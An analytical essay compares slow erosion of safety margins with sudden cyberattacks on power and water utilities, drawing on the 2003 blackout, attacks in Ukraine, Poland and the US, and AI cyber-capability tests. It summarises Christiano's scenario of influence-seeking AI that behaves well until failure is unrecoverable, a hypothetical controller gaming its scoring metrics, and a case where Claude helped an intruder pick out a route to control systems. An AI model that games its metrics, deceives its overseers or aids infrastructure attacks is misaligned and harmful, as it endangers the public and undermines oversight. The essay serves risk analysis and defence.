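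Between 15:05 and 15:57, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines failed because the company had let the trees beneath them grow too tall. Neighbouring organisations phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted the reports because they conflicted with the outdated information the operators had. The lower-voltage network began to fail at 15:39. Another major line, Sammis-Star, disconnected at 16:05:57, and by 16:12 the region had broken into separate electrical islands.

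In the task force's simulations, the grid could still withstand any one of more than 800 possible losses just before 15:05, so it met the N-1 rule. After the first line failed, it no longer did. These results don't support the idea that the margin shrank steadily all afternoon. The simulations also showed that if Eastlake 5 had still been running, the grid could have lost that line and remained secure. The generator's shutdown had removed protection against a second loss while the grid still passed the test for one.

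Two other protections had weakened in ways the N-1 calculation could not reflect. Trees had grown towards the lines over several seasons, and the operators had lost their alarms. The regional coordinator, MISO, might have noticed the danger, but its own state estimation software was not working effectively, and it could not fully identify FirstEnergy's condition until 16:04.

The 2003 blackout was therefore mostly a gradual failure that ended suddenly. Years of inadequate tree cutting and skipped planning studies fit the definition well, though those decisions concerned maintenance and planning more than live control. The last hour fits less well, because the line failures were separate events rather than a series of acceptable-looking commands. None of the task force's four groups of causes involves an intruder. Grids usually collapse in minutes whatever the cause, so a fast collapse is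 not evidence of a sudden attack.

### Two theories of AI catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a similar contrast on a much larger scale, between two ways AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. The "decisive" hypothesis describes an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system that nobody can stop. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse.

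Kasirzadeh separates the decisive and accumulative hypotheses by their causes. In the decisive case, one system disrupts almost everything, and each step makes the next easier. In the accumulative case, several AI systems each affect a different part of society, such as markets or public trust, and damage in one part makes the others more fragile. A thought experiment set in 2040 ends with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets already weakened by manipulation, and public distrust then hampers the recovery.

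In both the accumulative hypothesis and the toy model, a margin shrinks until a trigger causes failure. The 2003 blackout also fits this pattern, since the grid could no longer absorb a tree contact that it could have absorbed earlier. But in Kasirzadeh's scenario, the grid attack is the sudden part, and most of the gradual damage happens elsewhere in society. "Decisive" is a poor description of a sudden intrusion at a utility, because the intrusion doesn't require superintelligence and people can usually repair the damage.

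Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to help anyone predict or prevent a catastrophe, and replies that this complexity calls for better monitoring of thresholds and early warning signs. The objection has force for society as a whole, because nobody knows how much distrust or market instability is too much, and the paper leaves the setting of thresholds to other work. A utility is in a better position because grid engineers can calculate whether the system would survive the next loss, and water engineers can calculate how many hours of supply a tank holds.

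Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier described a slow and a sudden catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the slow one, AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and increasingly fail to deliver what people actually want, such as less crime. People correct the measures until the systems become too complex for them to do so. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

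Gradual failure could happen on a small scale at a water utility. Suppose a controller is scored on keeping electricity bills low and never letting a tank fall below its legal minimum. It could learn to pump only when electricity is cheapest and keep the tank nearly empty in between. The measures that managers see would look good every day, but if a pump failed, a town whose full tank would last twelve hours might have only three hours of water.

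The comparison weakens after that. An engineer who notices the problem can require the controller to keep eight hours in reserve, which is far easier than defining a good society. Christiano also has much more capable systems in mind. An online commenter on the essay wrote that *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, whereas K-water's dosing models are narrow.

In Christiano's sudden catastrophe, some AI systems seek influence for themselves and behave well until society would be unable to recover if they failed. Many automated systems then fail together, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. Nothing in K-water's decision trees resembles influence-seeking, but automated systems can fail together without it, as generators did in Spain in 2025.

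Christiano adds that people who fix every small failure promptly may never get a medium-sized warning. For example, if a water utility's night staff correct the AI's chemical dose a few times a month and nobody counts the corrections, the system will look reliable to managers.

### Is gradual failure the worse danger?

Detection depends more on whether somebody reads an independent measurement than on how fast the failure develops. One argument that gradual failure is worse is that losing 10 MW of margin a week does not set off an alarm the way stopping a pump does. But slow changes leave traces in hourly meters, laboratory samples and N-1 calculations, and intruders can also hide, as Volt Typhoon did for at least five years.

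The next premise is that a loss nobody notices keeps growing. Critics can answer that slow harm leaves time to correct it. Christiano accepts this for the early stages, and NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) described the blackout's causes as preventable beforehand and correctable. In the toy model, a check every 13 weeks that restored the full margin would limit the loss to 130 MW and the weekly risk to about 1.3% instead of 5%.

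This objection holds only if operators notice the failure. After its first line failed in 2003, FirstEnergy had about an hour before the Sammis-Star line disconnected. NERC's rules gave operators 30 minutes to make the grid secure again, so they had time to act, but they didn't because they did not know they needed to.

A further premise is that once a system has lost its safety margin, an ordinary disturbance can do as much damage as an attack. The 2003 blackout shows that this is possible on a grid. But unlike an ordinary disturbance, an attacker can choose the worst moment, strike several places at once and interfere with repairs. The premise is also weaker for water, where one plant's gradual failure mostly harms its own customers.

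If many utilities buy the same AI model, one flaw could erode all their margins together. K-water trains its models on each plant's own data, which makes identical errors less likely, although a mistake in the shared design could still reach every plant. Shared software also helps intruders, because one weakness can give them access to many utilities. Scale therefore worsens both gradual failure and sudden intrusion, so it is not a reason to think either is the greater danger.

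Utilities have long guarded against gradual failure by calibrating instruments, drawing water samples by hand and planning for the next equipment loss. The remaining premise, that utilities prepare for hackers and neglect slow decline, overlooks these habits. It becomes more plausible if a utility drops them because the AI seems reliable.

The premises give good reason to think gradual failure is worse than sudden intrusion wherever the margin can shrink faster than anyone independently checks it, but they don't show that it is worse everywhere. The margin can shrink this way between laboratory samples at a plant that relies on one chlorine analyser for both its controller and its operators' screen. If staff test the water by hand every day and act on the results, an intruder who can change the dose within the hour is the greater threat.

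## Sudden intrusions and the damage they have done

Intruders have opened breakers in Ukraine, cut off heating in Lviv and stopped a water plant in Minnesota. Service usually returned within hours or a couple of days, even where intruders had spent months inside the network. Staff who could still run the equipment by hand did much to keep the outages short.

### From access to a physical effect

An attack on a utility can begin like an attack on any office network, perhaps with a stolen password. The intruder then has to find a way from the office network into the operational technology (OT) and learn what the equipment does, which can take months. If the utility has connected a controller directly to the internet, the intruder can skip most of that work.

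An intruder who reaches OT can open a breaker or stop a pump by sending the equipment a command. The intruder can also cut operators off, for example by changing a password so the control room can't reach a PLC. Engineers call this loss of view when operators can't monitor the equipment, and loss of control when they can't command it.

A pump doesn't always stop when operators lose contact with its PLC. If the PLC still has its program and its sensor, it may keep filling a tank with nobody watching. This becomes dangerous if something else goes wrong, or if the PLC needs a reading from another site that it no longer receives.

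After an attack, staff close breakers or start pumps by hand. Customers may have service again within hours, while the utility spends weeks or months rebuilding its computers. News reports usually give only the length of the outage.

### Three attacks on Ukraine's grid

The first publicly confirmed blackout caused by hackers happened in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Intruders had entered the office networks of three regional electricity companies months earlier and collected staff passwords. That afternoon they took over operators' screens and opened breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to roughly 225,000 customers for up to six hours.

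The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, and flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Power returned that evening, but the companies ran with reduced automation for months.

On 17 December 2016, an attack on a single transmission substation near Kyiv cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity for around an hour. Malware known as Industroyer sent the commands to open the breakers, whereas in the 2015 attack people had opened them one at a time through the operators' own screens. Dragos argued in a 2019 analysis that the attackers had also tried to disable protection relays, so that operators who hurried to restore power would damage their own equipment. The attempt failed. If Dragos is right,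 the attackers meant the worst damage to happen during the recovery.

The third attack came on 10 October 2022, during a wave of Russian missile strikes. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported a year later that the intruders had been in a Ukrainian utility's control system for up to three months before they switched off substations. They wiped office computers two days later. Mandiant did not name the utility or say how many customers lost power or for how long. The missile strikes also make it hard to tell how much harm the hackers did.

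The evidence of who carried out these attacks is stronger than for most cyberattacks. In 2020, the US Justice Department charged six officers from one unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over operations that included those behind the 2015 and 2016 blackouts. Mandiant attributed the 2022 attack to the same unit, which security companies call Sandworm. The charges have not gone to trial, but governments and private investigators reached the same conclusion from separate evidence.

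### Heating in Lviv and wind farms in Poland

In January 2024, a cyberattack on a district heating company in Lviv, in western Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heating in freezing weather. Repairs took almost two days. According to Dragos, the intruders sent commands that made the heating controllers work from inaccurate measurements. A bad level sensor affects a tank controller in much the same way, but in Lviv the error was deliberate and residents felt the result the same day.

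Dragos thinks the intruders may have got in as early as April 2023, which would mean they were in the network for about nine months. It found connections to internet addresses in Moscow but did not name a culprit. Russian involvement is plausible in wartime Ukraine, but it is less certain than in the earlier blackouts because attackers can rent or borrow addresses almost anywhere.

The attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 was broader but did less harm to customers. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer incidents, reported that the attack hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attackers damaged control and communication equipment at the wind and solar farms, and the grid operator lost contact with the sites, but they kept generating power. At the heating plant, security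 software blocked a program designed to wipe the computers, and the heat stayed on.

CERT Polska judged that the grid would have remained stable even if all the affected farms had stopped. The intrusion was still serious, because the attackers destroyed equipment at dozens of sites in midwinter, and a grid with less margin might have become unstable.

Russia was probably responsible for the attack, but investigators disagree about which Russian group carried it out. CERT Polska linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group that others associate with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security company ESET attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and Dragos reached a similar view with moderate confidence.

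### The disputed blackout in Caracas

Parts of Caracas lost power on 3 January 2026, as US forces attacked the city and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump suggested that American expertise had turned off the lights. The New York Times later reported, citing unnamed US officials, that a cyberattack had cut power to most of the city for a few minutes and to some neighbourhoods for up to 36 hours. Venezuelan officials said that US strikes had damaged substations.

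Both accounts could be true. A cyberattack might explain the short outage across the city, and bomb damage the long ones in a few districts. The public case for a cyberattack rests on statements from the side claiming success, without a technical account like those investigators published about Ukraine. Hackers plausibly played some part, but the Caracas outages are weak evidence of how much a cyberattack alone can do.

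### The attacks on American water systems in July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Most cases involved the equipment operators use to monitor and control their sites remotely. According to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*, state officials counted a system as "impacted" if investigators found malicious activity there, whether or not anyone lost water.

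The attack on Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, had one of the clearest physical effects. The attackers shut down the operating controls, which stopped the well and the treatment plant, according to WTOP's *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). The city asked residents to use less water for a few hours. Workers noticed the well malfunctioning before any automatic alert reached them. They isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, as the mayor confirmed in CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*.

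No one in Braham lost water, because the city's tower typically holds about two days' supply. At normal use, a 90-minute stoppage would drain about 3% of that.

Larger places coped similarly. Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, lost communication with its water equipment until Tuesday afternoon, but crews kept the system running. South St. Paul found a problem early on Monday and switched to manual operation without interrupting service. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that Maple Plain also used manual procedures, and that officials in all four communities said the water remained safe. Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Michigan then disclosed attacks on nine of its own systems, all of which were operating safely.

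Some utilities elsewhere had more trouble. The Record reported that the Clayton County Water Authority, which serves about 300,000 people near Atlanta, had confirmed a temporary disruption to part of its operational systems. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Water Signal* adds that water pressure dropped, the authority told customers to boil their water, and service returned within hours. CISA (2026) said on 30 July that attacks on water utilities' controllers had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations".

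Counts of the American victims differ because they measure different things. The FBI had reports from at least seven states by 30 July, and The Record put the number at 12 or more the following week. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, puts the figure at 100 municipalities. CISA later said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems during July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. CISA's figure counts the systems attackers targeted over the whole month, not the plants that stopped working.

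A second CSIS study counted cases by state. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) lists the study's figures as 36 in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama. Minnesota's high count may partly reflect how thoroughly the state looked for cases.

### Why some pumps stopped

*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, gives the fullest official account of the method. The attackers reached PLCs that utilities had exposed to the internet, then changed the devices' network addresses and passwords. Operators could no longer monitor the equipment and sometimes could not use it. At least one organisation also found that the control program had changed at several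 sites.

The two agencies said the damage depended on whether a PLC only monitored equipment or also controlled it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. They also noticed that outside contractors had given several victims similar network set-ups, which may have helped the attackers repeat their success.

Utilities told the FBI that they had experienced pressure loss and flooding. CSIS had praised the affected states for their quick use of manual controls and backup water, which it said prevented severe effects "such as flooding or contamination". The FBI's account shows that these measures did not prevent all flooding, although most of the utilities that publicly described their response kept water flowing.

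*NO EXPLOIT REQUIRED*, by the pseudonymous analyst cyberwarrior76, argues that the public record still does not explain why the pumps stopped. A changed password does not obviously stop a pump. Some pumps may have depended on a level reading from a tank at another site. If the network link broke, a pump could have stayed off while the tank drained or stayed on while it overflowed. That could explain both the pressure loss and the flooding, but so could changed control programs, and the FBI and EPA did not give a cause for either.

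Replacing the password and address is enough to recover if the attacker only broke the connection, but if the attacker changed the program, a pump that restarts may still be unsafe.

### Who attacked the water systems

Officials have said much less in public than the press has about who was responsible. The FBI and EPA referred only to "malicious cyber actors". Minnesota's investigators saw similarities in timing and technology, but had not established that one group was behind every case. CSIS wrote in its commentary that the US government had not confirmed that Iran was responsible.

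Unnamed officials went further. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 31 July that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was likely responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion. CBS News' sources said investigators were also considering whether someone had posed as Iranian to stir up trouble during the US-Iran war. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after our water now* reported that an industry memo obtained by the press relayed a state intelligence-sharing centre's assessment, which tied the attacks to Iranian-affiliated hackers. But Nextgov/FCW's *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (2026) found that the memo presented no direct evidence for this.

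The circumstantial case for Iran is fairly strong. Iranian hackers have attacked water systems before, and CSIS lists an attempt to raise chlorine levels in Israeli water in April 2020. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told the Associated Press that investigators would be right to treat the attacks as Iranian "until proven otherwise". CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, also claimed responsibility. CSIS cautions that Iranian groups exaggerate their attacks for publicity, so the claim is weaker evidence than a technical match would be.

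Several of these reports may rest on the same intelligence, and another group could imitate a familiar method. Iran is the most likely culprit for the wave as a whole, but the public evidence supports roughly moderate confidence at most. Confidence should be lower for any single town, since nobody has shown publicly that every attack had the same source.

By November, officials were still speaking about Iran in general terms. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in written testimony that Iranian government hackers and pro-Iranian criminals had targeted American water, energy and other sectors since the war began in February, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) quotes him describing past Iranian attacks as localised,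 with minimal damage. Neither article reports that he attributed the July attacks on Minnesota to Iran.

The FBI was also investigating a theft of files from Micro-Comm, a Kansas company that makes PLCs for water utilities. The company discovered the theft on 31 July, in the middle of the wave. A ransomware group that says it wants money claimed responsibility, and the breach was apparently unrelated to the wave, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Hack of water sector supplier draws FBI scrutiny*. Coincidences like this are a good reason not to attribute every intrusion in a busy month to the same attacker.

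### What a visible attack can hide

Four days before the Minnesota attacks, the FBI, CISA and other US agencies updated *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning numbered AA26-097A about an Iranian campaign that had disrupted PLCs since at least March 2026. According to the update, the intruders had altered the data on operators' screens. They had also changed control programs in ways that disabled critical alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without anyone receiving a warning.

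The FBI found that intruders at one American victim had loaded a changed program onto a PLC. It kept the instructions that ran the downstream equipment but added others that overrode the equipment's safety limits. An operator could watch such equipment work normally for weeks and discover the missing protection only when something else went wrong.

Suppose a pump normally stops when a tank reaches five metres, with an alarm at 5.2 metres and an automatic shutdown at 5.4. If an intruder disables only the alarm and the shutdown, the level still rises and falls as usual, and hand-read gauges match the screen. The tank overflows the first time the normal stop fails. If the intruder also freezes the displayed level, operators may not know about the overflow until a neighbour reports it.

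The first change removes safety margin without affecting service, so it fits the definition of slow sabotage better than sudden intrusion. Someone removed the warnings on purpose in the 2026 campaign, whereas FirstEnergy's operators lost their alarms in 2003 because of a software fault.

An intruder can combine an obvious attack with a hidden one. Staff who find a locked controller may stop looking once they have fixed it and the pumps restart. The agencies therefore told utilities to compare the program running on each PLC with a known good copy, and to check backups for malicious changes before restoring them. They also advised blocking remote changes with the physical switch that some PLCs have. Staff need to check the program first, because otherwise the switch locks in any changes the intruder made.

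This advice applies to a town like Braham, which restarted its plant from a backup, though nothing public suggests that the backup was unsafe. The advisory and the July notice list different controller models, and the advisory describes more elaborate changes than most July victims reported. cyberwarrior76 argues that the press has merged two separate campaigns. The agencies attributed the campaign in AA26-097A to an Iranian-affiliated group, but that attribution does not necessarily apply to the July wave. The advisory also does not prove that the July attackers left hidden changes behind.

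Advisory AA26-097A also gives some reason to doubt that the attackers struck on impulse, because it lists internet addresses that the group used from January 2025. CSIS calls the water attacks opportunistic but notes that Iranian hackers drew on technical access going back to that month. The addresses do not show that the group was inside any particular plant for 18 months, so it remains unknown how long the attackers had access to most victims' systems.

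### The outages of November 2026

After a summer of attacks, many people suspected hackers when a series of American computer failures disrupted Microsoft email, air travel and banking in November 2026. *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that intelligence and homeland security leaders blamed routine maintenance and patching when they spoke to a House committee on 18 November. Mullin was "98% confident" that foreign adversaries had not hacked the systems, according to the Straits Times' *'Malicious' activity not behind US tech outages, say security officials*. None of the failures the officials described was at a power or water utility.

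CISA's figures were also evidence against a coordinated attack. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, an official at the agency compared the outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found only a small increase. The period had seemed exceptional because a few of the failures were well known. The comparison can't rule out an attack on any single system, but together with the FBI's finding of no malicious activity, it makes maintenance the better explanation.

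A short power cut in Israel caused similar confusion on 26 November. The Israel Electric Corporation blamed a short circuit for outages of about 20 minutes, according to Cedar News' *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages* (2026). By the next day, Industrial Cyber Brief's *Reports claim cyberattack caused blackouts across Israeli cities* (2026) had repeated a Times of India report of a cyberattack, but warned that nobody had confirmed the cause. The outage shouldn't be counted as a successful intrusion, because short circuits are common and no public evidence supports the report of an attack, though a utility has some reason to play one down.

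### How the cases compare

The table gives the time that customers or operators went without normal service. Rebuilding the control systems often took longer.

| Date | Target | Physical or operational effect | Duration and recovery | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Three Ukrainian electricity companies | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours; crews closed breakers by hand | Russia's GRU, high confidence |
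| December 2016 | Transmission substation near Kyiv | About a fifth of the city's electricity lost | About an hour; operators restored power manually | Russia's GRU, high confidence |
| October 2022 | Ukrainian utility, not named | Substations switched off during missile strikes | Not published | Sandworm, according to Mandiant |
| January 2024 | Heating company in Lviv | More than 600 buildings lost heating | Almost two days | Russia suspected; Dragos named no group |
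| December 2025 | At least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a heating plant | Remote contact lost; power and heat continued | No customer outage; damaged equipment to replace | Russia likely, agency disputed |
| January 2026 | Caracas | Much of the city lost power | Minutes to 36 hours, by press accounts | US role claimed; cyber contribution unproven |
| From March 2026 | PLCs in several US sectors | Altered screens, disabled alarms and shutdowns | Not published | Iranian-affiliated group, officially attributed |
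| July 2026 | Water systems in at least 12 US states | Lost view and control; some pressure loss and flooding | About 90 minutes at Braham, longer elsewhere; manual operation | Iran suspected, no public official attribution |

No public account of these cases describes an attack through an AI controller, meaning a learned model that controls equipment. The attackers used operators' screens, purpose-built malware and ordinary controllers with fixed programs. Attacks through those ordinary controllers would count as attacks through AI only under the broad official definition, which treats a PLC's ladder logic as AI. CISA said in August that hackers were using AI to make attacks on one manufacturer's controllers easier, but that AI was among the attackers' tools.

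A plant with a learned controller would still be exposed to every attack in the table. The model's set-points would reach the pumps through PLCs like those that attackers locked in July, so an intruder who cut off the operators could also cut off the AI. The plant would then need people who can run it by hand, as Plymouth's and South St. Paul's crews did.

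## How AI changes what attackers can do

AI could help an attacker break into a utility's systems or, once inside, cause a chosen physical effect. So far, the evidence that AI helps is much stronger for breaking in than for causing physical effects. Causing a chosen effect takes knowledge of the process, such as how much a chemical dose can change before an alarm sounds and how the operators will respond. According to Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, the 2015 attackers spent six months learning how the Ukrainian operators worked.

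AI can help attackers break in by finding flaws in software. POWER magazine's *Project Glasswing* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers. Anthropic was using the model to get the flaws fixed. Utilities are slow to install fixes, so an attacker with a similar model would have longer to exploit a flaw at a utility than at an ordinary office.

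### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, in northern Mexico. This was part of a wider campaign against Mexican government organisations. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos to analyse the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

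The attacker used two commercial AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Claude helped to plan the intrusion and wrote, tested and revised the tools, while the GPT models processed the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long but relied on publicly known techniques. Dragos found that AI did in hours the tool development that would traditionally take days or weeks.

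The attacker asked Claude to survey the office network and had not told it to look for operational technology (OT). During the survey, Claude found a server that passes data between the OT and the office systems. Staff could use the server's web page to monitor and control equipment. Claude identified the server as relevant to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Two rounds of automated password guessing failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems or could see how the plant was running.

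Monterrey is therefore evidence that AI can help an intruder notice a route towards OT, but not evidence of what the intruder could have done to the water supply after getting in. WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing centre, concluded in its notice *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) that AI lets more people target OT but does not "yet" introduce new techniques.

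It is hard to say how much difference Claude made, because nobody can rerun the intrusion without it. A patient human intruder might also have recognised the server. Dragos argues that recognising it usually takes considerably longer than the few hours it took here, and that the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of OT. Dragos sells OT monitoring and recommends it in the same account, but it also says that it has not seen attackers use AI that can disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and that it found no new ability specific to industrial equipment.

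### AI-written scripts aimed at controllers

On 19 August 2026, US agencies described a more direct use of AI. Advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), warns that attackers were using AI to write scripts for exploiting industrial controllers and were disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The attackers looked for controllers that were open to the internet or poorly protected. Energy and water were among the sectors they targeted most.

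The agencies called this an active threat. The attackers had gone beyond scanning and were reading data from controllers and writing data to them. The agencies judged that the likely purpose was reconnaissance, testing and preparation for later disruption. The advisory says unauthorised access "could" cause equipment damage and safety incidents, but does not report that either had happened.

The agencies also say that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to develop working attack tools. This is plausible because much of the work is turning public documentation into code, which language models do well. But an attacker can use a script to change a number in a controller's memory without knowing what that number does in a particular plant. It might be a chlorine set-point or an unused counter.

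Public claims that AI has helped cause physical damage are weaker. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Iran had used a Chinese AI model in cyberattacks that disabled refrigeration at French supermarkets. He offered no evidence for the link, and Chinese state media denied it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). As of October, nobody had publicly attributed the year's attacks on American water utilities to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

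### What the models achieve in tests

Laboratory tests give a better idea of what the models can do when nobody stops them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges, where a model has to complete a whole chain of steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives results for two ranges. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes one of them, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

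Two companies have run tests closer to industrial practice. The consulting firm Booz Allen built an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant's network, with real controllers and a robotic arm. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on water, power and other industrial systems, as Yeni Şafak reports in *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

| Test | What the model started with | Result | What the test left out |
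|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, "The Last Ones" (32 steps, office network) | Access to the network | Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 | Breaking in; active defenders |
| AISI, "Cooling Tower" (7 steps, industrial controls) | Access to the network | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts | Breaking in; active defenders |
| Booz Allen's model plant | The network's boundaries | Models met all eight objectives | A utility's live process and customers |
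| Frenos's planning study | Information about the site | Top three models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts | Carrying out the plans on real equipment |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that no model had completed the "Cooling Tower" range. Shortly afterward, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, and three completions are statistically compatible with anything from about 7% to 65%. The completions do show that current AI can perform the task.

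AISI describes the networks in its ranges as small and undefended. A real utility may have staff who watch for intruders, so a model whose activity is easy to detect might finish the range but fail at the utility. But AISI also limits how much text a model can process in each attempt, and thinks performance would probably improve with a larger allowance. In February, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the models it tested afterwards exceeded that trend. A result from May therefore probably understates what the best models could do by the end of the year.

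In Booz Allen's fastest reported run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The models also worked around some failures on their own. When one model's change to an operator screen had no effect, it traced the problem to having edited the wrong copy and took over the right one. Some defences held for a time, including a controller that at first rejected a stop command. The test rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before moving anything physical.

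Moving a robotic arm is a physical effect, but it's easy to tell when it has worked. An attacker who wanted to cause a particular shortage or overdose at a utility would have to predict how the water or electricity would respond, and the test didn't measure that ability.

Frenos's headline figure of 90% also calls for caution. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*, which draws on a report by Axios, adds that the three best models achieved full success in only 17.9% to 31.9% of cases. Frenos found that models sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. An engineer could spot and fix these gaps, but a novice might not notice them. The 90% figure may therefore reflect how AI helps experts more than how it helps beginners. Frenos, like Booz Allen, sells security services and benefits when utilities take the threat seriously.

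### What $100 billion of damage would take

None of these tests shows how large an attack AI could make possible. Matthew van der Merwe addressed that question in July 2026, in GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*. GovAI, which researches AI policy, wanted to know whether a grid attack causing $100 billion of damage is a useful scenario for deciding when AI models need costly safeguards.

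The report estimates that such an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is 700 million person-days, which implies a cost of about $143 per person per day without power.

GovAI's figure looks reasonable in a rough comparison with the blackout of August 2003. The official task force cited estimates that the blackout cost $4 billion to $10 billion in the United States. If the 50 million people affected went without power for a day and a half on average, that is about $50 to $130 per person per day, without adjusting for inflation.

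A scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's gives a much higher cost, partly because it counts knock-on losses over several years. In the scenario, a cyberattack leaves 93 million people in 15 states without power (Fortune, 2015). Lloyd's put the economic loss at $243 billion for outages averaging about four days, or roughly $650 per person per day. At that rate, an outage affecting 100 million people would cause $100 billion of damage in about a day and a half.

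No recorded attack comes close to the scale of GovAI's scenario. If each of the 225,000 customers who lost power in the 2015 Ukrainian attack represented two or three people, the six-hour outage amounted to at most about 170,000 person-days without power. GovAI's scenario is several thousand times larger, which is consistent with GovAI's description of the difference as four orders of magnitude.

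Keeping 100 million people without power for a week is particularly hard because grid operators know how to restart a grid after a collapse. An attacker would have to physically damage equipment that is slow to replace, or cause a cascading blackout and then keep disrupting the recovery. GovAI examined both routes and found no single technical step that would stop an attacker. The main constraint appears to be the capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

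Even a small risk of discovery at each site makes an attack on many sites likely to be discovered somewhere. Suppose an attacker needs hidden access to 100 sites, and each site has a 2% chance per month of discovering the intruder. The chance that no site discovers anything is 13% over one month and about five in a million over six months. Real campaigns can survive some discoveries, as Volt Typhoon did, so the attacker's odds of success would not fall this steeply.

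GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed to prevent it. An AI system that let unskilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably create more serious dangers in other fields first. The most capable states may already be able to carry it out, but outside a war they have strong reasons to fear retaliation, so it is unclear how making the attack easier for them would change the risk.

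### Why $10 billion is a lower bar

GovAI considers attacks that cause $10 billion of damage "qualitatively easier", and $10 billion a more useful warning threshold. At the same cost per person, that corresponds to 50 million people without power for about 34 hours, close to the scale of the 2003 blackout, which happened without an attacker. An attacker who could set off a similar cascade would not need to destroy equipment or keep disrupting repairs for a week, and would need to hit fewer targets if the grid's safety margin had already shrunk, as it had in 2003.

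An easier attack can still be difficult. In one model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a leading state-level group cuts off power to about 1 million customers of a large American grid target. Assuming 2.5 people per customer, that outage would have to last four weeks to cost $10 billion at GovAI's implied rate. The attackers in that model want to do billions of dollars of damage without triggering certain retaliation, which supports GovAI's view that states would hesitate to launch a $100 billion attack.

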